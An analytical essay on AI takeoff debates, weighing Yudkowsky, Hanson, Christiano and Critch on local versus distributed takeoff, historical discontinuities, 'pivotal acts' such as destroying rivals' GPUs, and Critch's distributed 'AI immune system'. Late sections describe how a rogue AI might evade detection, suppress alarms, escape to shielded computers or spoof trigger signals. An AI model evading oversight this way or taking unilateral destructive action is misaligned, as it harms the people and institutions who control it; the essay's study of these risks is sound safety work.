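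Yudkowsky agreed that AI progress should look at least somewhat different from evolution's, since people are deliberately trying to make AI general. But he didn't think it followed that an AI with most of human generality, and perhaps a tenth of the impact, would come first.

I think Christiano has the stronger argument here, although he hasn't shown that thresholds don't exist. Whether they exist may not matter much for locality. Humans kept their advantage because chimpanzees couldn't copy it. If AI crosses a threshold because one company trained a bigger model, other companies that can afford a model of that size will cross it soon afterwards, unless the first company acts before they do.

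### Many specialised services

Drexler extends the idea of uneven progress by describing AI as many separate services, which he calls comprehensive AI services. Developing a new service involves collecting data, proposing designs, and running tests. As AI takes over these jobs, AI research speeds up across the industry, though no system is rewriting itself. The services have general intelligence as a collection, and a lone newcomer would have to beat a specialized service at every task to overtake them.

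Yudkowsky had replied to this sort of picture during the debate with Hanson. IBM's Deep Blue could beat people at chess and do nothing else, but he doubted that anyone could build a machine that did only biology research, because a system that could replace a human biologist could also learn many other jobs. He compared a machine limited to biology to a global economy that can manufacture toasters but not dishwashers or light bulbs.

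He looks mostly right about this. The same large language model now translates, writes software and answers questions about biology, and companies often build their specialised products on top of it. This is evidence against Drexler's account of what the systems would be like, but much weaker evidence against a nonlocal takeoff, because several companies sell such models and their customers can switch between them.

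### How often technology jumps

Both sides kept picking their own examples from history. *AI Impacts' Discontinuous progress investigation (2015)*, which the group expanded until 2020, was an attempt to avoid this by looking for sudden jumps in many technologies.

The researchers collected about ninety suggestions of technologies whose progress might have jumped, then looked for historical data on them. For each new record, they calculated how many years of progress it represented at the previous rate. *AI Impacts' Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives the example of a measure that stood at 600 five years ago, had been rising by 2 a year, and reaches 800 with a new invention. That is 100 years of progress in 5 years, so the discontinuity is 95 years. The researchers called a jump of more than a hundred years large, and called it robust if they judged that it clearly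 broke an established trend.

Grace (2020) reports that, across 38 trends, ten events caused large, robust discontinuities and another 53 caused smaller or less robust ones. About 32% of the trends had at least one large, robust discontinuity. These large, robust discontinuities accounted for about 14% of all the progress in the data.

The first nuclear weapons are the clearest case of sudden technological progress. Over about a thousand years, the power of explosives relative to TNT had risen from around 0.5 to 2. In 1945 it jumped to about 4,500. If the old trend was exponential, this jump equaled more than five thousand years of progress. Other cases are less impressive. The *Great Eastern*, a steamship of 1858, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, but it lost money for years and never filled its holds.

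The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, supports Yudkowsky's point about hindsight. Aeroplanes had been getting faster and flying further for years, but this didn't affect the record for crossing the ocean until one could fly the whole way. That flight was about four times as fast as the best liner. Someone who followed the progress of aeroplanes could have anticipated the change, but it would have looked like a sudden jump to anyone watching only the crossing record.

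The study also gives Christiano some support. Features of products, such as the size of a ship, had about 4.6 discontinuities per trend, against 0.7 for everything else. Features are often not what people mainly want, so this fits his claim that progress is smoother where people are really trying, but Grace lists that explanation as a question for future work. The two AI trends in the study had no substantial jumps. Chess programs improved so steadily that a result four years ahead of the trend stands out, and AlexNet, the neural network behind a famous 2012 advance in image recognition, was only a few years ahead of a very short trend.

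The 32% is too high for technology in general because the researchers went looking for jumps. *A prior for technological discontinuities* finds big discontinuities in 12 of 50 technologies. It guesses that about a third of those would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, or 4 in 50 (8%), and suggests that even this may be too high. Large jumps are therefore unusual, but common enough that we shouldn't rule one out for AI.

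A jump in capability also doesn't guarantee a lasting lead. Nuclear weapons were the most dramatic jump on Grace's list, and the United States' monopoly on them lasted only four years.

### How the 2008 predictions have fared

Yudkowsky's and Hanson's main predictions can't be tested until the takeoff happens, but both men also made many smaller ones. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, written around 2023, scores the smaller predictions for which there was evidence by then. It covers their original posts and their later arguments up to 2013.

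| Question | Hanson | Yudkowsky | Verdict around 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is Cyc, a huge hand-written database of facts, a promising route to AI? | Yes | No | Yudkowsky |
| Which comes first, brain emulation or other AI? | Emulation, slightly more likely | Other AI | Yudkowsky |
| Will AIs easily share what they have learned? | Yes, as designs converge | No | Hanson |
| Will improvements to one AI help other projects? | Yes | Mostly not | Hanson |
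| Does progress depend more on algorithms or on computing power? | Gives more weight to computing power | Algorithms | Hanson |
| Does AI need the knowledge that humans have built up? | Very much | Much less | Unclear |
| Will progress come from a few big insights or many small ones? | Many small ones | A few big ones | Leans to Hanson |

Overall, Hanson did a little better than Yudkowsky. The points he got right matter more for this subject than the ones he got wrong, because sharing between projects and the need for expensive hardware both affect whether one project can get far ahead of the rest. Yudkowsky had guessed that a mind about as smart as a human's could run on a 2008 desktop computer, or perhaps one from 1996. Instead, the computing power used in major training runs doubled about every six months between 2012 and 2020.

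Readers disputed some of the scores. One was surprised to see Hanson win on sharing, since two language models can't swap what they know by exchanging their internal representations, and one can only train on the other's output. Another said that developers mostly throw old systems away and train new ones from scratch, which is closer to what Yudkowsky would have predicted. The same reader gave Yudkowsky clear credit for expecting AI to arrive soon and be very general, and Hanson clear credit on the importance of computing power, huge investment and large projects that sell to the world.

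Events since then have mostly strengthened Hanson's position on sharing. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, without publishing its training method. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 and publicly described its method. R1 did about as well as o1 on several mathematics and programming tests. DeepSeek also used R1's output to train smaller models designed by Alibaba and Meta. So training on another model's output turned out to be quite a good way to pass on ability, even between different designs. Spending on computing power has kept rising steeply, and brain emulation is still nowhere near economic use.

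The dispute over human knowledge has become harder to judge. In 2017 DeepMind's program AlphaGo Zero learned to play Go at a superhuman level without studying any human games, and Yudkowsky claimed this as a win. Hanson called it weak evidence, because his view had always allowed that narrow tools could do without human knowledge. Large language models then seemed to support Hanson's view, since they learn from an enormous amount of human writing. Newer reasoning models still start from that writing, but they gain much of their skill by practising on problems whose answers a computer can check. This is partly a return to AlphaGo Zero's method, but in a far more general system.

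Hanson's predictions on questions about locality have held up better than Yudkowsky's, but they were tested in years when people did most of the research, published much of it and took what they knew to new employers. Yudkowsky was mainly predicting what would happen once AIs did that work. Hanson's record gives some reason to trust his reasoning about what would happen then too, but one good run of predictions about human researchers is weak evidence for how a company would behave if its best researchers were all AIs.

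## The argument for a pivotal act, and the lead it assumes

If one project did get far ahead, its leaders would have to decide what to do about the projects behind it. Yudkowsky thinks they would have to stop them, and soon. He gives his reasons in *AGI Ruin* (2022), a long list of points about why he expects AI to kill everyone. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with roughly human abilities across the board.) The argument is spread over several items in the list. Put in order, it has five steps:

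1. Several groups will become able to build an AI that could kill everyone.
2. If even one of them fails to control such an AI, the result is a catastrophe.
3. Persuasion and regulation will not stop all of them in time.
4. The first group to have a powerful AI it can control will be able to stop the rest.
5. So that group should stop them.

Steps 1 to 4 are predictions and step 5 is a recommendation. Rejecting any one of the predictions removes this reason to accept the recommendation.

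### Why rivals are a danger

Yudkowsky expects several groups to build dangerous AI because suitable chips are widely available and researchers keep improving and publishing their methods. He guesses that two years after the leader becomes able to destroy the world, five other groups will be able to as well. Weaker groups follow, with smaller and smaller shares of the world's computing power. An agreement among all the powerful groups to hold back would only postpone the danger, unless progress in both hardware and software stopped completely everywhere. In 2008 he had thought that improvements would hardly spread between projects, but by 2022 his argument depended on rivals catching up quickly.

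Rob Bensinger, who worked with Yudkowsky at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), made the argument most directly. He expected the last stage of AI development to be "pretty competitive", with many groups deploying AGI and at least one of them destroying the world. He concluded that one of the first groups has to find a fast way to keep AGI from spreading. Bensinger complained that most people in AI safety would have called the premise obvious but had avoided this conclusion for years, partly because it sounded weird and scary.

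For Bensinger, then, competition is what creates the need for a pivotal act. Suppose each group that builds a dangerous AI has a 10% chance of losing control of it, independently of the others. With one group the risk is 10%. With the leader and Yudkowsky's five followers it is about 47%, and with twenty groups it is about 88%. A very careful leader can reduce its own 10% to nothing and barely change the total. (The calculation assumes that nobody can contain a single failure, which many people dispute.)

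Yudkowsky adds that nobody gets a second try. Engineers normally learn from their failures, but they can't learn from one that kills them. People who expect a slower takeoff often reject this second step too, because they expect smaller disasters to come first, while developers can still correct their mistakes. So even this step is easier to accept if one AI suddenly becomes too powerful to stop.

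### Whether persuasion could be enough

Critch argues against pivotal acts in *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022). He had heard the case for them from dozens of people, at least a dozen of whom assured him they weren't joking. As he summarizes it, they argue that AGI could cause human extinction, and that if the first group with safe AGI lets other projects continue, one of them will probably cause it. They conclude that the first group should destroy the others' hardware.

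Critch agrees with both premises but says the conclusion doesn't follow, because an AI company doesn't have to do everything itself. It can show influential outsiders what its systems can do, and they can help bring in regulation. The argument as he states it does have this gap. But one commenter replied that the people he had met had made no logical mistake and were just much more pessimistic than Critch about convincing the world's institutions. In other words, they were relying on step 3, which Critch's version leaves out.

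In the LessWrong discussion of *“Pivotal Act” Intentions*, the researcher John Wentworth defended this pessimism by pointing to gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous in order to study them. The world has not banned it, despite many proposed rules and many frightening results. A ban on that research should be much easier to get than a ban on dangerous AI, because everyone knows what a plague is and there is no huge economic incentive to make viruses worse.

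Another commenter thought governments might react differently to AI, because a virus mainly threatens people, whereas a convincing demonstration that an AI could overthrow a government would threaten the state itself. Someone else pointed out that COVID-19 had put both the United States and China under heavy strain, so states have reasons to fear viruses too.

Wentworth's example is a good reason not to expect a ban soon after the first frightening demonstration. But he also claimed, without giving a calculation, that aiming for a unilateral act makes success more likely "by multiple orders of magnitude" than aiming for a joint one, even after allowing for how others would react. We can't infer a company's chance of succeeding alone from the poor chance of persuading governments.

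### Why a weak act would not do

Yudkowsky's usual example of a pivotal act is to "burn all GPUs", the chips AI developers use to train and run their systems. He says he doesn't advocate it. He considers all the pivotal acts he knows of too far outside acceptable opinion to discuss comfortably, so he chose a crude one that slightly overstates how powerful an AI a pivotal act would require. The example also serves as a test for AI safety ideas, because many of them sound less clever once somebody asks how they would help control a system that could shut down every GPU in the world.

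*AGI Ruin* rejects the hope for a "pivotal weak act", stating that "There are no pivotal weak acts." Such an act would be something that an AI could do while still too weak to be dangerous, that would stop every other AI from destroying the world a year later, and that people couldn't already do without AI.

One of his reasons is that people have looked for one and failed. Another is that rival developers don't want to be stopped and are "on roughly the same level as you", so if ordinary human ability were enough to stop them, somebody could do it today. The AI therefore has to do something its makers could not have worked out, and an AI that can do that is not safe merely because it is weak. For example, he thinks using a language model to improve public debate would not prevent Facebook AI Research from destroying the world six months later.

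The makers also can't practise the pivotal act itself. They might train an AI on millions of attempts at a safe task, but they can't let it fail a thousand times at shutting down the world's AI hardware, because people would notice. The AI's good behaviour has to carry over from safe training to a single, very different real attempt. Yudkowsky compares such a system to a nuclear core, which would melt down if its operators stopped maintaining the conditions that keep it stable.

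This is a strong argument against plans that rely on harmless AI, but a weaker one against plans that rely on an AI that is superhuman in one field and ordinary in the others. One participant in these discussions hoped for a system that could design revolutionary machinery while remaining no better than a human at hacking or manipulation. Yudkowsky thinks skills can't be separated that way, just as nobody can build a system that can drive red cars but not blue ones. The breadth of today's language models supports him to some extent. But a system can do many things without doing them all equally well, and Christiano expects AI to pass humans at different tasks at quite different times. Nobody has shown that such a narrow system would be enough for a pivotal act, but Yudkowsky hasn't ruled it out.

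Others look for less destructive acts. One proposal is to use AI to run thousands of fast copies of the best human thinkers, who would monitor AI projects worldwide and intervene only when something dangerous was about to happen. The usual objection is that anyone who could run these copies could already run something smarter than a human, so the danger would arrive before the copies could prevent it.

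"Control" in step 4 means something weaker than perfect safety. Yudkowsky would accept an AI that carried out a pivotal task with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. He thinks developers are not on course to reach even that standard.

If they never reach it, nobody can use a powerful AI to stop the others, and the argument fails at step 4. Yudkowsky and MIRI now favor a halt to development instead. *The Problem*, a statement of MIRI's position on artificial superintelligence (ASI), gives the main way to avoid catastrophe as "to not build ASI at all", at least until scientists agree that it can be done safely. According to a review in Lawfare, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares also call in a book for a suspension of all efforts to make machines think. A worldwide halt would need the kind of cooperation that step 3 assumes will come too late. Even if a group that controlled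 a powerful enough AI should use it for a pivotal act, the argument is of no use if no group can control one.

### Need and ability

The five steps combine two separate claims. The first is that a pivotal act is needed, because other projects would otherwise cause a catastrophe. The second is that some actor can stop those projects. The table shows how one claim can be true without the other.

| Situation | Need: would others otherwise cause a catastrophe? | Ability: can one actor stop them? | What follows |
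|---|---|---|---|
| A clear leader with followers behind | Yes, once they catch up | Yes, until they catch up | The argument for a pivotal act applies |
| A clear leader nobody can catch | No | Yes | The main danger is the leader itself |
| Many equals in a fragile world, where one failure is enough | Yes | No | Safety depends on agreement or regulation |
| Many equals in a robust world, where others can contain a failure | No | No | No single act is needed or possible |

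Only a clear leader with followers behind it has both the need and the ability to carry out a pivotal act, so the argument mostly fits a local takeoff, though not every one. In Yudkowsky's most extreme scenario from 2008, a rival seven days behind had no hope of catching up. A leader that far ahead could deal with dangerous projects whenever they appeared, so it would have no deadline. One could call this permanent protection a pivotal act, but it would no longer be urgent. The outcome would then depend on whether the leader's own AI was under control and what the leader did with it.

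In a fragile world of equally powerful actors, everyone can see that the reckless projects should be stopped, but no one is strong enough to stop them. *AI Regulation May Be More Important Than AI Alignment For Existential Safety* concludes that without a pivotal act "what keeps us safe is regulation". Even if a few laboratories learned to build safe superintelligence, regulators would still have to restrain everyone else. The actors could also work together, and Critch proposes something like this in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, where many people and institutions each carry out part of the action.

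In a robust world, nobody has to stop every careless project beforehand, because the other projects are strong enough to limit the damage when one goes wrong.

A pivotal act therefore depends on rivals being close enough to be dangerous but far enough behind to be stopped. The leader needs time both to make its AI controllable and to carry out the act before they catch up. At different points, Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* puts the next groups six months, a year, two years or three years behind the leader. If the lead is one year, and the leader needs nine months for the work on control and six months for the act, it will finish three months too late. It could finish in time by skipping half of the safety work, but it would then have less reason to trust its AI.

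The lead also has to provide enough power. In a slow takeoff, a project could be a year ahead with only a somewhat better product and be unable to stop anyone, whereas in a very fast takeoff, six months might be enough for an enormous advantage. Bensinger can expect a competitive race and still hope for a pivotal act, but only if a short lead in time gives a project much more power than its rivals.

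People connected pivotal acts with local takeoff quite early. MIRI's *February 2017 Newsletter* (2017) announced a post by Jessica Taylor on the motivations for the group's research into highly reliable AI designs. Taylor's argument began with the first AI systems capable of pivotal acts. One reader objected that there might never be such a system, only a collection of systems that could save the world if they acted together. The reader thought it unclear whether the collection should count as capable of a pivotal act if its members wouldn't cooperate. The reply conceded that pivotal acts "mostly make sense in the context of local takeoff". The worry in a nonlocal takeoff was that AIs with goals hostile to humans would find a way to cooperate with each other.

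A comment on *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* describes a trade-off between technical and political ability. The extremes are someone who could build an all-powerful, obedient AI in a basement without any political support, and someone who already ruled the world and so would not need the AI. Realistic plans lie in between. A company backed by a powerful government could perhaps stop its rivals with a smaller technical lead than it would need alone, although the actor would then be the government as much as the company.

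### Six explanations for the emphasis on pivotal acts

One LessWrong user was puzzled that so many discussions of AI safety assumed that a single actor would decide the future. To the user, progress seemed to be heading towards a very large number of language models that use tools, including other models, rather than one system that improves itself until it has a large share of the world's computing power. The user offered six explanations for the emphasis on pivotal acts.

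| Explanation | Does it require a local takeoff? |
|---|---|
| The first system to reach a certain level will quickly outstrip all others combined. | Yes. This is a local takeoff. |
| A pivotal act will probably be impossible, and the world will then be fine. If one is possible, the world is doomed without it. | Yes, but only as an unlikely case to prepare for. |
| A pivotal act will probably be impossible, and the world will then be doomed. People should plan for the only case in which they survive. | Yes, however unlikely it is. |
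| A pivotal act is possible even among many comparable powers. | No, but the user couldn't think of a reason to believe it. |
| Many powerful agents will reach an agreement and carry out the act together. | No. |
| Something else. | Unclear. |

The three explanations that require a local takeoff lead to very different plans. If a local takeoff is likely, preparing for a pivotal act could be the main strategy. If it is unlikely and the world is otherwise safe, preparing is a kind of insurance. If it is unlikely and the world is otherwise doomed, people should prepare anyway, just as a card player who can win only with one particular card plays as if it will come up. This last explanation is dangerous if it's wrong, because it would justify neglecting regulation in worlds where regulation could have worked.

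A pivotal act among equals would be possible only if some form of attack were much easier than defence. Each of the equals could then stop all the others, and it is hard to see why the careful one would act first. An agreement among powerful, independent agents is more plausible, but such a joint decision is closer to what Critch has in mind than to one project acting alone.

The user guessed what Yudkowsky would answer, giving 50% to the first system outstripping all the others, 15% to planning for the only survivable case, 25% to "something else" and the remaining 10% to the other options. So at least 65% went to explanations that require a local takeoff. This is only one reader's impression, but it fits *AGI Ruin*, where Yudkowsky wants the act to happen while the number of groups with AGI is "few or one".

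### What having the option would reveal

The blogger Scott Alexander took a position between Critch and Yudkowsky in the LessWrong discussion. He agreed that nobody should found a company to commit a pivotal act. But if a well-meaning group unexpectedly found itself able to destroy all competing AI projects, he thought it should perhaps do so.

Alexander's reason is that the group can learn about the world from having the option. If its AI can destroy every competing project, then powerful AI has already arrived, other groups are probably close behind, and takeoff is fast. Regulation has also been too weak to prevent this group from building the system. The group might have expected a slow takeoff with many comparable competitors a year earlier, but it should no longer expect one. Someone can therefore think a pivotal act is very unlikely to make sense and still agree that it would make sense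 for a group that could carry one out.

Alexander's critics raised two objections. The first was that a sensible group would have noticed all this long before it finished its AI. That affects when the group should change its mind, not whether it should. The second, more serious objection was that an AI might not have to be especially impressive to destroy the competition. It might take a month to find and exploit some flaws in widely used software, which would hardly prove that takeoff was fast. The ability to sabotage computers is weaker evidence of a local takeoff than the ability to overpower the world, though such sabotage might not hold rivals back for long.

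A group that has the option must still decide when to use it. Alexander was worried about groups that act before they know whether their own AI is safe, and he wanted them to compare that risk with the risk of waiting. Suppose a group's AI has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe if the group uses it now, and a 10% chance after six more months of work. If there is a 25% chance that a rival causes a catastrophe in those six months, waiting carries a total risk of about 33%, so the group should act now. If the nearest rival is two years behind and poses no danger yet, waiting carries a risk of only 10%, so the longer lead favors waiting.

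Many people who disagree about pivotal acts nearly agree once they assume the same kind of takeoff. One researcher who expected a distributed takeoff planned to solve the technical problems and persuade developers and governments to adopt the solutions. That researcher would be "much more open to dramatic pivotal acts" if one laboratory unexpectedly invented an AGI that could soon destroy the world. Another participant thought such cases too unlikely to justify much planning. A third was more confident than Alexander that the first AGI systems could perform a pivotal act.

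Christiano estimates a one-in-three chance of a fast takeoff, and someone in the discussion gave a similar figure. But he defines a fast takeoff only by how quickly the economy grows. It can grow that fast with a dozen companies level with each other, so his estimate doesn't measure how likely it is that one of them could stop the rest.

### How much time an act would buy

A group that destroyed every AI chip in the world might gain only a few years, because governments could rebuild the factories. Wentworth agreed that destroying the chips would not be a pivotal act unless something also prevented people from making new ones. The critic he was answering thought this made the plan hopeless, because every government would treat the group as an enemy. The critic argued that the group would then need an AI that could defeat all their armed forces, and would probably have to become a world government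 to keep order afterwards. Wentworth replied that some acts might not anger governments, and suggested propaganda produced by AI. The critic considered propaganda on that scale another way of taking over.

Under Arbital's strict definition, a delay is pivotal only if somebody has a plan for using the time. One reader of *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific*, a post by the LessWrong writer Raemon, proposed delaying AGI by ten years and using the time to solve alignment. The reader expected alignment to be much easier once people know what AGI looks like, but not easy enough for OpenAI to solve within the lead of about six months that the reader thought it had at the time. The delay would give a group with that lead twenty times as long for research.

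Ten years may still be too short. Another reader liked that Yudkowsky's proposed acts would hold the danger back for as long as necessary, because predictions that people will manage something very new within a set number of years are often wrong. An open-ended delay is safer, but it demands much more from the leader, which would have to turn a technical lead of a few months into lasting control and keep enforcing the ban against people with strong reasons to evade it.

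Even permanent control over rivals might not provide much time, as another LessWrong writer argued in a post about an AI that shuts down all competing projects. Wentworth objected to the title's reference to a pivotal act, arguing that an act that doesn't buy ample time isn't pivotal. Another reader pointed out that Arbital counts the upload of the fifty researchers as pivotal although they might fail. The writer changed the title and later offered a new example, in which an AI permanently stops all competing projects with the approval of the United Nations Security Council. The people in charge then come under pressure from within to choose the goals of a more powerful, permanent AI. They have several good options and one with a flaw that nobody has noticed. If they choose that one, people live long and happy lives, but the AI gently persuades them to have fewer and fewer successors, and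 humanity dies out after a few dozen generations. The example is far-fetched, but the point about time doesn't depend on its details. A leader that has stopped every rival no longer faces the pressure of the race, but it can still be rushed by its own members or by the public it answers to.

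## The argument for many smaller steps by many actors

Bensinger had complained that people in AI safety avoided the obvious conclusion that one of the first groups with AGI would have to stop the rest. One reply in the discussion of *AGI Ruin* was that many researchers disagreed with this conclusion rather than avoiding it, because they expected AI to develop in a way that would make a single decisive act unnecessary.

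These researchers don't expect an AI that could destroy the world to appear suddenly among harmless ones, or any project to get a vast lead. They think signs that AI systems are pursuing the wrong goals will appear early, and that if the problem is hard to fix, many smaller disasters will come before any AI can cause the largest one. No one would then have to prevent catastrophe with a single act in a short window. Instead, many people would do the work of a pivotal act in pieces, by keeping well-controlled projects ahead of badly controlled ones and by using human overseers or other AIs to catch failures early. This work would have to continue until everyone had adopted good safety practices. On this view, a developer who wants to prevent a catastrophe should get better at supervising the AI it already has.

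The AI researcher Richard Ngo argued along these lines in a series of debates with Yudkowsky, and Christiano has a similar view. Christiano thinks well-behaved AI can shorten the dangerous period by speeding up alignment research and by giving people convincing evidence of the risk. It can also use up opportunities that a hostile AI would otherwise exploit. For example, if ordinary AI has already found and fixed most of the weak points in the world's software, a hostile AI has fewer ways to break in.

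Another critic objected to dividing history into the time before anyone has AGI and the time after, because each generation of partly trustworthy AIs might make the next slightly less likely to be dangerous. Yudkowsky's argument leaves little room for such gradual improvement, because he expects the dangerous systems to be very different from the ones people practised on.

The reply to Bensinger expects both that capability will be spread evenly and that people will get early warnings and act on them, but the first can happen without the second. An even spread would leave no one able to carry out a pivotal act, but the act would be unnecessary only if people got those warnings and acted on them. Whether they do depends more on how gradual the takeoff is than on how many projects take part. In Critch's "Flash economy", for example, no system gets far ahead, yet governments would have only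 a few months to notice the danger, agree on a response and carry it out.

In the same reply, the author also conceded to Bensinger that they had met many people with no plan for overall success in either kind of takeoff. The author thought this was a worse mistake than ignoring pivotal acts because they seemed unlikely.

### Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes

Critch agrees with Yudkowsky that humanity is on a dangerous path and needs to change course. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, he defines a pivotal outcome as a new state of the world that puts humanity on a much safer path. If a single person, institution or AI system brings it about, that is a pivotal act. If several institutions each make part of the change, Critch calls it a pivotal distributed process, or pivotal process for short.

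Critch's example is an "AI immune system", in which the whole internet, including satellites and household devices, becomes much more secure. A worldwide network of devices can also use an electromagnetic pulse to disable any equipment that appears to be running a rogue AI. Critch asks readers to assume for the sake of argument that this would make the world safe, since he only wants to compare two ways of achieving it.

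If one AI company built the whole system, it would have to change software on other people's computers and place its devices in countries that never agreed to have them. It would also decide by itself which AIs count as rogue. Any government that found out would have good reason to treat the company as an attacker. If the company's own AI were faulty, the fault could spread everywhere at once.

Suppose instead that many institutions build it. Software companies and satellite operators secure their own products. One firm designs the pulse devices and others manufacture them. Each country decides whether to install them on its territory and who may set them off. The finished network could be physically identical to the company's, but nobody would have broken into anything to build it. The first countries to install it could also discover its faults before the rest adopted it.

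Critch thinks a pivotal process is safer because it doesn't change the whole world at once. He also thinks it is easier, because a company that plans to change the world alone alarms everyone else and has to hire people willing to violate other people's property and borders. He admits that getting many actors to cooperate is usually harder than acting alone, and he doesn't predict that humanity will manage it.

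Critch agrees with Yudkowsky that there are no pivotal weak acts. Yudkowsky concludes that somebody must learn to control an AI strong enough to be dangerous, while Critch concludes that nobody should try to get the entire result from one source. If hundreds of institutions each do a small part, it may be that none of them needs an AI that powerful.

This answer invites an obvious question. If each part is small enough to be safe, people could start today, so why haven't they?

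### Enlisting outsiders

Critch would answer that the people with the power to act don't yet believe they have to. The demonstrations he wants AI companies to give could change their minds. A company could start giving them well before it has AGI, because it will probably already have developed some abilities that outsiders thought were impossible or nothing to worry about.

Critch also replaces "the group allows" with "the world allows" in the premise about what happens if the first group lets other projects continue. A company is only one of the actors that could stop a reckless project. Governments already have police, courts and armies, and most people accept their right to close a dangerous business.

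He thinks humanity should be able to destroy hardware in an emergency, to shut down an AI that has escaped onto the internet or one that an irresponsible country is developing unsafely. He prefers electromagnetic pulses to explosives because they do less damage to everything else. But he opposes AI companies planning to build this ability themselves, partly because of how rivals would react to the plan. He still expects companies to give governments advice and some of the necessary infrastructure.

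A single laboratory could do a great deal in this way. It could find and publish a reliable method of alignment, run experiments to test whether standard training makes AI systems seek power, or develop safety practices that its competitors can afford to copy. Publishing a complete solution to alignment might even count as a pivotal act under Arbital's definition, which doesn't require force. It wouldn't require a local takeoff either, because the laboratory would be giving its rivals something they want. But the rivals would have to use it, and a method that doubles the cost of training would probably not spread without some pressure.

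Wentworth's example of gain-of-function research counts against this hope, but the evidence from COVID-19 is more mixed. One participant in these discussions argued that a shock can change politicians' priorities even if it doesn't make them smarter, which helps anyone who has prepared. Somebody who already had vaccine factories, trial designs and good contacts at the US Food and Drug Administration could have got a vaccine approved much faster when the pandemic began. On this view, people should draft rules and build relationships with officials before there is much demand for either.

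Another participant pointed out how much governments' first responses to COVID-19 had varied, from very poor in the United States to quite competent in Taiwan. A sceptic replied that Taiwan may have done well because of its experience with the 2003 outbreak of SARS, a related disease. If so, most countries would lack the equivalent experience with AI, and Taiwan's success would be weak evidence of how they would respond.

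The sceptic is right that Taiwan was unusual, but its experience with SARS also supports the case for many smaller steps. Supporters of smaller steps expect people to learn from smaller disasters how to handle larger ones, and Taiwan seems to have done that after SARS. But the places that learned from SARS were mostly the ones it hit. A serious AI accident in one country might likewise produce good rules there and very little elsewhere, which isn't enough if a single careless project anywhere can cause a catastrophe.

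### Gains from small shifts

A commenter on Critch's proposal argued that thinking about pivotal acts makes people overlook useful plans. One example was a programme with an 80% chance of getting 20% of AI developers a year to take safety seriously. If it works and each year convinces 20% of the remaining developers, it would reach about two-thirds of all developers in five years and almost 90% in ten, though no single year would be pivotal.

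Arbital's card game has the same feature. Together, eighty cards that each add one percentage point of red aces have the same effect as the pivotal card, but someone looking only for pivotal cards would reject all eighty.

Many small gains can still leave the total risk high. In the earlier example of twenty equally risky groups, making thirteen of them perfectly safe lowers the total risk from about 88% to about 52%. This is a large improvement, but catastrophe is still more likely than not. The last few groups to become safe reduce the total risk the most, and they are likely to be the hardest to persuade.

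One researcher compared AI with nuclear power, where heroic acts can matter a lot. Firefighters can supply emergency cooling, and armed police could have prevented the Chernobyl disaster by storming the control room, shooting everyone in it and shutting the reactor down safely. But the researcher thought most safety comes from other measures, including those that stop one failure from causing the next. This makes sense for reactors, which engineers can study and improve over decades, but whether it applies to AI depends on whether the early failures are survivable.

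The commenter thought the disagreement came from two deeper ones, about how suddenly changes will happen and how likely humanity is to fail. People who expect sudden changes look for a sudden rescue, while people who expect gradual changes look for many small corrections. People who think failure is almost certain may also accept a wild gamble that would look foolish to anyone more optimistic.

Bensinger rejected the comparison with gambling. He likened a pivotal act to the specific key to a specific lock, and said that someone who needs that key isn't trying to make the future less predictable. He also denied having a general taste for sudden change. He expects AGI to be a new invention, different in kind from the language models of 2022, and he expects general intelligence to be very powerful. If both are true, the danger will arrive quickly and people will have to act quickly. The commenter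 still suspected that an underlying intuition about suddenness made all these beliefs seem plausible to the same people.

Bensinger's account of his reasoning is coherent, and it makes his case for a pivotal act depend on the kind of takeoff he expects, so evidence for a more gradual takeoff weakens that case. The commenter gave roughly a 2% to 5% chance that a pivotal act planned as such would be the solution, while Bensinger gave about the same chance that a pivotal process would be what saved the future, if anything did. Bensinger suggested that each side publicly encourage people to take the other's idea seriously, even while thinking it unlikely to work.

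### Who would run the immune system

Yudkowsky responded to Critch's immune system proposal by asking who would control the pulse devices, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what they would do to a country that refused to be monitored. He also asked whether the plan included killing political leaders with AI drones to limit civilian casualties, and who would control the drones. He said he had chosen "burn all GPUs" as his example to be frank about how frightening such plans are, and that Critch's proposal might sound less frightening only because it is vaguer.

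Another reader suggested that perhaps nobody can currently name a route to a pivotal outcome that most people find politically acceptable. If so, having many actors doesn't avoid the problem that made Yudkowsky reluctant to discuss his real candidates for a pivotal act.

Yudkowsky is right that dividing up the work doesn't make the result gentler, since a pulse destroys a computer no matter who sends it. But he overlooks the importance of who has legal authority to act. A government that shuts down a data centre on its own territory, under its own laws, is using a power governments use all the time, whereas a company that does this to a competitor in another country is committing sabotage and perhaps starting a war. Critch's version therefore needs much less illegal force wherever governments agree. If one refuses, the others must either tolerate a gap in the network or use the kind of force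 Yudkowsky asked about.

#### Whether an AI could hack it

Yudkowsky also asked what "way more secure" meant, and whether it required AI with superhuman skill at security to rewrite the world's systems so that nobody could break into them, even through hardware flaws. His example was Rowhammer, an attack that repeatedly accesses one part of a computer's memory until electrical interference changes the data stored next to it.

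A commenter who knew hardware security well thought this threat was exaggerated. A Rowhammer attacker has to know exactly which hardware and software the target uses, run code on it, and keep that code running for minutes to days without crashing the machine. Engineers can make all of that practically impossible by building a device that accepts very few inputs and runs only code that nobody can alter, and by having three separate computers check one another's results. Safety-critical systems can work this way, and building them doesn't require superhuman AI.

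This is a good answer for the pulse devices but a poor one for the system that triggers them. To recognize a rogue AI, a detector would have to take in huge amounts of data from untrusted computers, process it in complicated ways and receive regular software updates. Another commenter argued that anything so flexible is probably open to attack by a sufficiently capable AI. The AI might suppress the alarm just long enough to move to shielded computers. It might also take over the process for deciding when to fire, or send a false signal that the devices had already fired.

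False alarms could be just as damaging. The hardware expert doubted that pulse devices of this kind could work without explosives, and compared the network to missiles that launch automatically. If the system checked 10,000 data centres once a day and wrongly identified a rogue AI in only one check out of a million, it would still attack an innocent data centre three or four times a year. If the network were in the United States and the data centre in China or Russia, the first mistake could be catastrophic. Critch's version would remove much of that danger by having each country control the devices on its own territory. Requiring a person to approve each attack would also help, but it would give a fast-moving AI more time to escape.

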